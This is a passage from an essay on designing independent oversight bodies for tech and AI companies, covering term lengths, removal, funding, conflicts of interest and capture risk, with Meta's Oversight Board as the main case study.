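With nine-year terms, each resignation lets a president appoint a majority a year sooner. A president would fill only four seats on schedule in a four-year term, one short of a majority, but a single resignation would provide the fifth.

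Ordinary departures are enough to have this effect. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year. After *t* years, the average number of original members still serving is:

original members left = (9 − *t*) × 0.9^*t*

After three years this comes to 6 × 0.729, or about 4.4. There is then a slightly better than even chance that the appointer has chosen a majority, two years ahead of schedule.

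A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term. If three members resign in one year and their successors all receive new nine-year terms, those three seats will open together nine years later, and the body's terms will be less staggered.

The calculation also holds only if the appointer needs five new people. On a body that already divides five to four, one new member may be enough, as in the earlier example of the median member. Staggering therefore protects a broad consensus much better than a narrow majority.

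Nor does staggering help if the appointer can simply dismiss everyone, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee.

Meta's board does little to stagger its members' terms. The first 20 members started together and can serve nine years at most, so any who have served without a break must leave in 2029. The bylaws require staggering only for the co-chairs' second terms.

The drawbacks of long terms are especially serious in AI because the field changes so fast. Someone who began a nine-year term in 2017 would have joined five years before ChatGPT appeared. She might still judge a company's honesty well, but she would need to keep her technical knowledge current to judge its test results.

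### Removal and renewal

A member of Meta's Oversight Board can be removed early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. If the board asks for a removal, two-thirds of the other members must vote for it and the trustees must agree. The trustees can also remove a member on their own if they find a breach.

The renewal rule is less obvious but may matter as much. Members who have fulfilled their contracts and want another term get one automatically, up to nine years in total. Without this rule, refusing to renew a troublesome member is a quiet way to dismiss her, and the one-year terms of the DeepMind Health reviewers made that easy.

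A rule that allows removal only for stated reasons is weak if the reasons are vague. The code of conduct of Meta's Oversight Board disqualifies a member over anything that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission". The trustees might therefore remove a member for an unpopular interview, although they cannot remove her for an unpopular ruling. A shorter and more exact list, such as bribery, leaking private data and repeated absence, would protect members better, but the trustees could not remove a member for misconduct that nobody had thought to include.

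### Empty seats and missing skills

A majority of the members of Meta's board must attend for a meeting to be valid, but deadlines make long vacancies less likely. The trustees have 30 days to judge a candidate, and the board has six months to find a new member if one of seven world regions loses its last representative. The board can keep working in the meantime, which is sensible because one resignation could stop every case if it had to wait for a replacement.

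The trust has a different safeguard. If it falls below three trustees and Meta appoints nobody within 90 days, a current or former trustee can ask a court to make the appointment. A deadline with this fallback is much stronger than a deadline alone, since whoever misses it loses control of the appointment. But the rule guarantees only three trustees, so Meta can leave the other three of the six seats empty indefinitely.

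For an AI oversight body, a deadline for filling a seat might matter less than the kind of person required to fill it. Schuett and colleagues suggest considering candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public reputation. Senior people can more easily influence a company's managers and get information, but they are harder to recruit. A well-known member brings publicity, but a very controversial one may put off other candidates.

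A charter could go further and require, for instance, that two of nine members have experience testing advanced AI models. This would stop an appointer from filling the body with generalists, but it conflicts with strict independence rules, since many people with that experience gained it at AI companies. The EPA had the same problem when it excluded scientists who held its grants.

As a partial solution, Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the board hire law firms, auditors or academics. They consider this somewhat wasteful if the company has already commissioned the same audit. The duplication seems worth the money when board members would otherwise have only management's account of the results, but members still need enough knowledge to choose good experts and question their findings.

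### Shares and later jobs

Anyone who works for Meta, or has a close relative in a senior job there, cannot serve on its Oversight Board. The code of conduct also counts a member's past employment at Meta as a conflict of interest. For shares, the code only requires members to disclose a stake of 5% or one that makes up a significant part of their wealth. Anthropic has a simpler and stricter rule that bans trustees from holding equity.

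Both companies focus more on what overseers own than on where they work afterwards. The bylaws of Meta's board set no waiting period before a former member may work for Meta, although members' contracts could include one. A cooling-off period of a year or two would make a job offer less useful as a reward, because the company could not be sure it would still want the person when the period ended.

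The ban burdens the members, probably more in AI than in law or banking, because a year away from the newest systems is a long time. A body could limit the ban to the company it oversees and pay people while they wait. If three members left each year and each received $200,000, the basic pay of a Meta trustee, the scheme would cost $600,000 a year. That is 3% of the $20 million that Schuett and colleagues give as the annual budget of Meta's board.

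Such a narrow ban would still let members join a rival. That seems acceptable, since a rival has no obvious reason to reward someone for having been lenient towards its competitor. The research on bank regulators also suggests that employers often want former overseers for their knowledge, so a ban on the whole industry would prevent many harmless moves.

### Money in advance

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board's decisions. They prefer an indirect arrangement like Meta's, in which the company pays a trust several years ahead. Meta promised in the bylaws to fund at least six years in advance, and its first contribution of $130 million would have covered six and a half years at $20 million a year. It later added $150 million. In *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*, the Oversight Board stressed that Meta cannot take this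 money back and that the trust can spend it only on the board.

The arrangement protects money that Meta has already paid, but Meta decides whether to pay more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the board. According to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), Meta had spent the past year dismantling much of its content moderation system and handing more of the work to AI and users.

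In May, board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to keep the board running through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new money at $13 million. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. If the $13 million is meant to cover the whole of 2028, it is less than half the earlier rate. Tolomia, citing Engadget, adds that Meta had so far transferred only half of the money for 2028 because talks about the board's future were continuing.

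The board would need an endowment to avoid such talks. At a 4% annual return, it would need $750 million to spend $30 million a year without touching the capital. Meta has given the board a little over $280 million in total. With an endowment, Meta would also have no financial way to correct a board that had stopped doing useful work. A compromise would be for a company to fund each year's work several years in advance, so that it would still face years of scrutiny if it stopped paying. Meta began with a similar arrangement but has let the reserve run down.

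### What the board can publish

Meta cannot edit the board's rulings. It has about three days to check them for people's private information, and it must reply publicly to recommendations within 60 days. The board also comments on matters outside its cases. In April 2025 it sharply criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration.

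The Oversight Board has continued to speak out while its future is in doubt. In September 2026 its co-chairs responded publicly to Meta's plan to test community notes, in which users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries (Oversight Board, 2026). In October the Board issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", an American protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals.

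These statements are fairly good evidence that the threat to the board's funding has not silenced it. They cannot show whether its rulings have become gentler, which would be harder to see.

Outsiders also have no way to connect a change in the rulings with a change of members. A panel of five members decides each standard case, and the board publishes dissenting views but not the panel's names. It withholds the names for the members' safety, a serious concern for people who rule on posts about wars and extremist groups, but this removes the best evidence of membership drift. An AI safety committee has less need for secrecy and could publish its members' votes once the details of a model were no longer sensitive.

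### Amending, overriding and closing

Changing the charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. Meta can rewrite the part of the bylaws that sets out its own duties only with the trustees' consent. If the change would take away a power the board already has, Meta also needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members.

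The same rules also stop the board from changing itself. In 2026 its members wanted to advise companies that make generative AI, arguing that their years of work on Meta's content rules would be useful there. That would require changes to the governing documents, and Meta had not moved forward with the idea. The trust's stated purpose covers content on "one or more online platforms", which probably includes other social networks but perhaps not a company that builds AI models.

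Meta would not get back the money it has already given if the board closed early. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. But Meta can let the money run out without anyone's permission, and a rule requiring a large majority to dissolve a body gives little protection if one company can end it this way.

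Schuett and colleagues mention another option that might make a company less tempted to close its ethics board. The contract could let the company's directors override a particular decision if they reach the same majority as the board did. If seven of ten board members voted to block a release, 70% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. The company could then lawfully reject a decision it could not accept without closing the board. An override would weaken the board, though less so if the directors had to publish their reasons.

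### When the rules protect the wrong people

Each of these rules protects bad overseers as well as it protects good ones. If companies have captured five members of the nine-seat body, nine-year terms keep those five in the majority for up to five years, just as they would protect a good majority from a hostile appointer. If the body also chooses its own new members, the five can elect a sixth who agrees with them, and the majority may never change.

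These rules also do nothing to stop the capture of sitting members, and long terms may make it more likely. A limit on total service is one of the few rules that help, because it eventually removes captured members. However, it also removes good members, and it doesn't ensure that the captured members' replacements will be better.

Protecting an oversight body's members from replacement makes sense if the appointer is likely to choose worse people, which is a reasonable fear when the company under scrutiny makes the appointments. It makes less sense if the first members were a poor choice, or if the appointer answers to voters and the members answer to nobody.

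The AI cases so far give more support to those who want protection. DeepMind's health review panel, Google's council and Axon's first board all ended after decisions by the companies they advised. No comparable case shows an AI body staying in place for years after industry had captured it. But hardly any AI body has had strong protection for long enough to test that danger, so the lack of such cases is only weak reassurance.

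Anyone who wants to control an oversight body can claim that its members are captured, so the person who appoints new members should not also decide whether to dismiss the old ones. Kennedy did both when he called the vaccine committee's members a rubber stamp for the industry, dismissed them, and chose their successors himself.

### Review, recall and shared appointment

An outside review examines a body's work without removing anybody. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation that would oversee several ethics boards, but they do not otherwise consider who should supervise a powerful one. Reviewers of an AI safety committee could sample the models it approved and check whether members had seen the most worrying test results and what they had asked about them. Outside review is the only remedy here that produces evidence before anyone loses a seat. Its weakness is that somebody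 has to choose the reviewers. At OpenAI, two directors who owed their seats to Altman's return chose the law firm that reviewed his dismissal.

Recall by a large majority acts faster, but it works only if few members are captured. Suppose the nine-seat body uses the rule of Meta's board, under which two-thirds of the other members, or six of eight, must agree to remove someone. If three members are captured, the other six can remove them one at a time. If four are captured, the other five are one vote short of removing any of them.

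Letting outsiders recall members solves that problem but creates another. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, which would help if the trustees became negligent but do harm if the trustees were right about a dangerous model. Requiring an independent finding of misconduct or neglect before any vote would be safer, but it would be slower and wouldn't help in an emergency.

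Shared appointment makes it harder for any one party to control an oversight body. If three separate appointers each fill three of the nine seats, none can reach a majority alone, however long it waits, and an industry that wants control has to win over two of them. At an AI company, the appointers might be the directors, the employees and an outside scientific body. But members may come to see themselves as delegates of whoever chose them, and an appointer can weaken the body by not filling its share of the seats. If the quorum is five, the body can still meet when one appointer leaves its three seats empty, but not when two do. Shared appointment therefore needs a deadline after which someone else fills the seat.

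The Secretary-General and the General Assembly share the power to make each appointment to the UN's AI panel. This keeps out extreme choices but makes vacancies more likely.

Shared appointment seems the best of the three remedies for protecting against a single powerful company, as long as the company agrees to it before any dispute begins. Review is more useful once a body is at work, because it can detect capture among members who have not been replaced. Recall is best kept for serious misconduct by individuals.

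A newer idea is to share the cost as well as the appointments. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2023 that an outside board could spread its costs and build up expertise by working for more than one company. One option in Meta's 2026 talks with its board was for the trust to create a new body that would serve other technology companies. If five companies paid equal shares and one withdrew, the body would lose a fifth of its income instead of all of it. But the five might all prefer a lenient board, and could threaten to leave together. The board's part-time members would also have to understand how five companies build and test their systems, when many existing bodies struggle to keep up with one.
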